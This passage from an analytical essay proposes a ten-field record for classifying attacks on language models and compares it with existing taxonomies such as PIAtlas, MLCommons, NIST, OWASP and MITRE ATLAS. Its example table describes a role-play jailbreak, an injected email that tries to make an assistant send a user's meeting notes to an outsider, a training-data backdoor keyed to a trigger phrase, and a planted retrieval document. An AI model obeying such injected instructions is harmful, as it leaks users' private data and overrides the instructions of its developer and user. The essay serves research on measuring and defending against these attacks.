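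One division in the MLCommons taxonomy fails this test. Maple and colleagues separate "plain" changes of wording, which a person makes for one prompt, from "transfer" changes, which come from automated rewriting or repeated testing and are meant for reuse. Both groups include paraphrases, so two identical paraphrases could belong in different leaves, and nobody could tell from the text where each one belongs.

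A *rule for combined attacks* has to cover counting as well as labelling. If labellers can record several techniques for one attack, a results table should state whether its rows count attacks or labels, and give the number of attacks separately.

*Agreement* should be reported for each field, because a good average can hide one that nobody applies consistently. The coders should work without seeing each other's answers or a model's, because otherwise it is hard to tell how much of their agreement comes from the written rules. This problem arises in the study by Iyer and colleagues, where the two experts saw a model's labels first.

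The *denominator* of a coverage figure can be less obvious than it looks. Of the 507 leaves in the taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues, 106 are placeholders for attacks that none of their 932 papers mentioned. The team added these from other security literature or by reasoning about possible threats. A benchmark that tested every type of attack in the papers would therefore cover only

401 ÷ 507 = 79 per cent

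of the leaves. Placeholders are a sensible way to look for gaps, but readers need to know that the total includes them.

*Versioned identifiers* prevent the kind of mistake that OWASP's renumbering can cause, where an old code leads to advice on a different risk. A designer should never reuse a code. Maple and colleagues similarly keep the meaning of their existing branches fixed and add leaves for new attacks, so that nobody has to relabel old results.

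### When to add or merge categories

Damianakis and Psounis publish explicit *rules for changing* PIAtlas. A proposed new class has to meet four conditions:

- It works by changing an aspect of the text that no existing class covers.
- Nobody can describe it as a technique of an existing class without changing how it works.
- It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
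- A different kind of defence targets it.

A proposal that fails either of the first two becomes a technique or a subtype of one. For example, Damianakis and Psounis classify filling a prompt with invented exchanges as structural spoofing, not as a new kind of attack, because it fakes part of the conversation. They treat gradual escalation as social engineering spread over several messages. Giarrusso and colleagues put both under "data poisoning", so the rules settle a difference in naming, at least for anyone who accepts the six classes.

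The third condition is easy to check and keeps one-off tricks from becoming classes. The fourth is a problem because, read literally, it would rule out a separate class for a new kind of attack that nobody yet knows how to defend against, which is when such a class might be most useful.

The rules for merging are also hard to apply. Two classes merge if one contains all the techniques of the other, or if models handle the two aspects of the text in a single decision. But Damianakis and Psounis describe their account of a model's decisions as a simplified picture of its behaviour, not of its architecture, so it isn't clear what experiment would show that a model makes one decision rather than two.

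A more practical version would keep the first three conditions and drop the fourth. It could also adopt Maple and colleagues' rule of merging categories that people cannot reliably tell apart, which would connect the revision rules to the agreement figures. Maple and colleagues also have a faster route for attacks that suddenly become prominent, through press coverage, rapid uptake by practitioners or interest from a standards body. Such an attack could get a provisional code until three independent sources had described it.

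### A short attack record

A taxonomy can meet these criteria by giving each attack a short record instead of a single name. The record proposed here has ten fields. It separates the attacker's role from their access, because two outsiders may have access to different parts of a system. It also has a field for whose rules the system breaks, because this distinguishes a jailbreak from a prompt injection under the working definitions.

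The table gives the record for four attacks. In the first, a user asks a model that has no system prompt to write harmful content as part of a story. In the second, an assistant summarises each new email a user receives, and a stranger posing as the user's boss sends an email telling the assistant to send the user's meeting notes to an outside address. In the third, someone edits web pages that a developer will collect as training data, so that a model will learn to write gibberish after an odd phrase. The fourth is the colleague's page about tea.

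| Field | Role-play | Injected email | Poisoned training set | Planted document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of attack | In use | In use | During training | In use |
| Point of entry | User's message | Incoming email | Training data | Folder that the assistant searches |
| Attacker's role | User | Outsider | Outsider | User's colleague |
| Attacker's access | Can send messages | Can email the user | Can edit pages that the developer collects | Can add pages to the folder |
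| Technique | Instruction manipulation; scenario framing | Instruction manipulation; social engineering | Examples that pair a phrase with gibberish | Instruction manipulation |
| Goal | Get harmful content | Steal private data | Make answers useless on cue | Promote a brand |
| Rules broken | Model maker's safety rules | Developer's and user's instructions | User's instructions, after the phrase | Developer's and user's instructions |
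| Persistence | Until the conversation ends | One reading of the email | Until someone retrains or repairs the model | Until someone deletes the page |
| Trigger | None | None | The odd phrase | None |
| Success test | A named judge finds the harmful content in the reply | The notes reach the outside address | Gibberish after the phrase, normal text without it | The assistant recommends the tea when asked about the kitchen |
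| **Summary** | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection | Poisoning and backdoor | Indirect prompt injection and retrieval poisoning |

The technique and rules broken fields can each hold several values. If an attack uses two points of entry one after the other, each step gets its own record, and the records share an incident number. This follows Howard and Longstaff's distinction between attacks and incidents. Every field also allows "other", "not applicable" and "unknown". For example, when the bank's chatbot gives tax advice, an outsider can't tell whether the customer overcame safety training or a system prompt, so the correct entry under rules broken is "unknown".

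The last row adds no information, because its four familiar words summarize the fields above. People who define a word differently can apply their own definition to the same records.

| Word | Working definition, in terms of the fields | A different rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | In use; attacker's text breaks the developer's or user's instructions | Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy: text enters through outside material |
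| Jailbreak | In use; breaks the model maker's safety rules | Maple and colleagues: the user must write the prompt, and it is also a prompt injection |
| Poisoning | Enters through data that the model learns from | NIST: any attack during training |
| Backdoor | Has a trigger that the attacker chose | A stricter rule: the attacker must also have altered the model or its training data |

Maple and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection, so the role-play is an injection by their rule but not by the working definition. Anyone with the records could recount the attacks under either rule, while a reader with only the names would have to guess which rule someone had used.

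The record also covers the false report that the office voted for the tea, which some schemes cannot classify. The report enters through the same folder as the original page, but the assistant does not break anyone's instructions by believing it, so it counts only as retrieval poisoning.

Even a complete record doesn't make two success rates comparable, because it describes only the attack. A tester also has to report the rest of the configuration, as Hong and colleagues recommend.

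### How six existing schemes measure up

The first table scores the three schemes that their designers have used to label attacks or build tests.

| Criterion | PIAtlas | Iyer and colleagues | MLCommons 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit and scope | Yes: a span of injected text | Yes: a type of attack on a model in use | Yes: a single-message jailbreak |
| One question per field | Yes: how the text works | Partly: the matrix has two axes, but one column is a delivery route | Partly: one criterion per branch, but some branches depend on how someone found the attack |
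| Observable facts | Yes: tests use the text alone | Partly: output or action is visible, but the defence bypassed can be a matter of opinion | Partly: the "plain" and "transfer" groups depend on an attack's history |
| Combined attacks | Yes: every class that applies | Partly: one cell each, with some combinations left out | Partly: a clear rule, but it leaves some attacks out |
| Agreement | Partly: one author and a model | Partly: two experts, who saw a model's answers | Partly: a design requirement, with a guide for labellers |
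| Coverage | Yes: shares and counts for each benchmark | Yes: covered and uncovered cells | Partly: results by category, but the attacks are secret |
| Identifiers and crosswalk | Partly: codes and a large crosswalk, but no second edition to test them | Partly: released categories and records | Partly: numbered versions and a change log |
| Rules for changes | Yes: conditions for adding and merging | Partly: suggested splits for overfull categories | Yes: stopping rules and a revision procedure |

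The second covers NIST's report, OWASP's top 10 list and MITRE ATLAS. The marks for OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection and for ATLAS depend largely on Damianakis and Psounis's summaries.

| Criterion | NIST | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit and scope | Partly: clear scope, but broad kinds of attack | Partly: risks to an application, some with no attacker | Yes: a technique used against an AI system |
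| One question per field | Partly: the poisoning categories mix methods and results | Partly: separate descriptions of an injection, but a mixed top 10 | Partly: tactics and techniques are separate, but techniques mix several axes |
| Observable facts | Partly: capabilities are easier to check than goals | Partly: routes are easier to check than "excessive agency" | Partly: actions are easier to check than the aims behind them |
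| Combined attacks | Partly: categories can overlap | Yes, for injections: several descriptions can apply | Yes: one attack can involve several techniques |
| Agreement | None known | None known | None known |
| Coverage | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Not its purpose |
| Identifiers and crosswalk | Partly: dated editions | Partly: dated codes and a crosswalk, but numbers change meaning | Yes: coded entries in dated releases |
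| Rules for changes | None known | None known | None known |

Adding up these marks would be misleading. PIAtlas gets the most partly because it covers only one field, technique, and by design leaves out the goal, the point of entry and most of the other information in the record. Its marks are a good reason to use its classes in that field, but they don't make it a complete description of an attack. ATLAS gets fewer marks but would probably be more useful to a team reconstructing a break-in step by step.

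Whoever writes the criteria also has an advantage. Maple and colleagues scored eight earlier frameworks against six requirements of their own. None met more than three, while the MLCommons taxonomy met all six. The criteria proposed here favour schemes built for measurement, and the last one draws heavily on PIAtlas. The standards bodies mostly aimed to provide a common vocabulary or a list of risks, so a low score doesn't mean they failed.

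### Objections

Ten fields give coders ten chances to disagree. If two coders agreed on each field 95 per cent of the time, independently, they would produce identical records only

0.95¹⁰ = 60 per cent

of the time. People who handle security incidents have raised a similar concern. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy* strongly advises organisations to exchange only the main categories, because subcategories would cause confusion, and questions whether using them even internally is worth the effort.

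However, few comparisons need all ten fields. Someone studying data theft through email needs only the goal and the point of entry, and coders with the same 95 per cent agreement would match on both about 90 per cent of the time. Benchmark designers can also fill in many fields without inferring them from the text, since they put the attack in the email and wrote the success test themselves. Technique is the field most likely to need trained coders. A team with little time could fill in just the point of entry, the goal, the rules broken and the success test.

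Single-axis schemes are easier to use, and Maple and colleagues chose a single hierarchy partly for that reason. The choice makes sense for their benchmark, where every attack is a text message from a user who can't see inside the model. Most of the record's fields therefore have the same value for every prompt, so the publisher could fill them in once and label each prompt only by technique. A benchmark can use the record and keep its single-axis scheme, as long as its publisher states what the scheme holds constant.

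Any list of attacks will also become incomplete as new ones appear. Howard and Longstaff quote Cohen, who thought a complete list of what can go wrong with information systems was impossible. Iyer and colleagues estimate that in the second half of 2023, 27 per cent of newly reported attacks extended their taxonomy, and that the rate then settled at about 18 per cent. They warn that errors in their automated extraction may affect these figures, but a list of attack types still needs frequent additions.

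Broad fields should change more slowly. Damianakis and Psounis argue that tool poisoning, memory poisoning and injections passed between agents are new channels for familiar kinds of text. In the record, each would add at most a new entry point and leave the list of techniques unchanged. Some attacks will still fit nowhere. Howard and Longstaff criticised an earlier taxonomy for its "other" categories, which suggested that its list was incomplete. An "other" value is more useful if people publish how often they use it, since a rising share would show that the field needs revising.

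Damianakis and Psounis tried using software to group similar attacks automatically across their 4,663 benchmark templates. They used a model that turns each text into numbers, with an instruction to represent how the attack was built. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the resulting groups matched their labels at 0.51, compared with 0.40 for grouping templates by benchmark. But two templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques landed in the same group only 0.3 per cent of the time, while random pairs did so 15 per cent of the time. The software was still responding to each benchmark's style of writing, so it is a poor substitute for labels when comparing benchmarks.

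The hardest objection to answer is that one more taxonomy adds to the problem. Damianakis and Psounis found 44 schemes and then added their own. The record is meant to avoid competing with existing schemes by reusing parts of them. Its techniques come from PIAtlas when the attack is text, and its goals could come from NIST. Howard and Longstaff similarly offered a small set of high-level terms and expected people to keep using their own more specific terms within them.

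Parts of the record already exist. PICorpus, Damianakis and Psounis's collection, includes the delivery route of each attack, so fields for the goal and the rules broken could be added to it. A benchmark publisher could also add the fields as columns without renaming any categories. But Howard and Longstaff also hoped that their terms would be widely accepted, and nearly three decades later researchers are making the same complaint about attacks on LLMs. If publishers don't fill in the fields, the record will become another scheme that someone has to map to the others.
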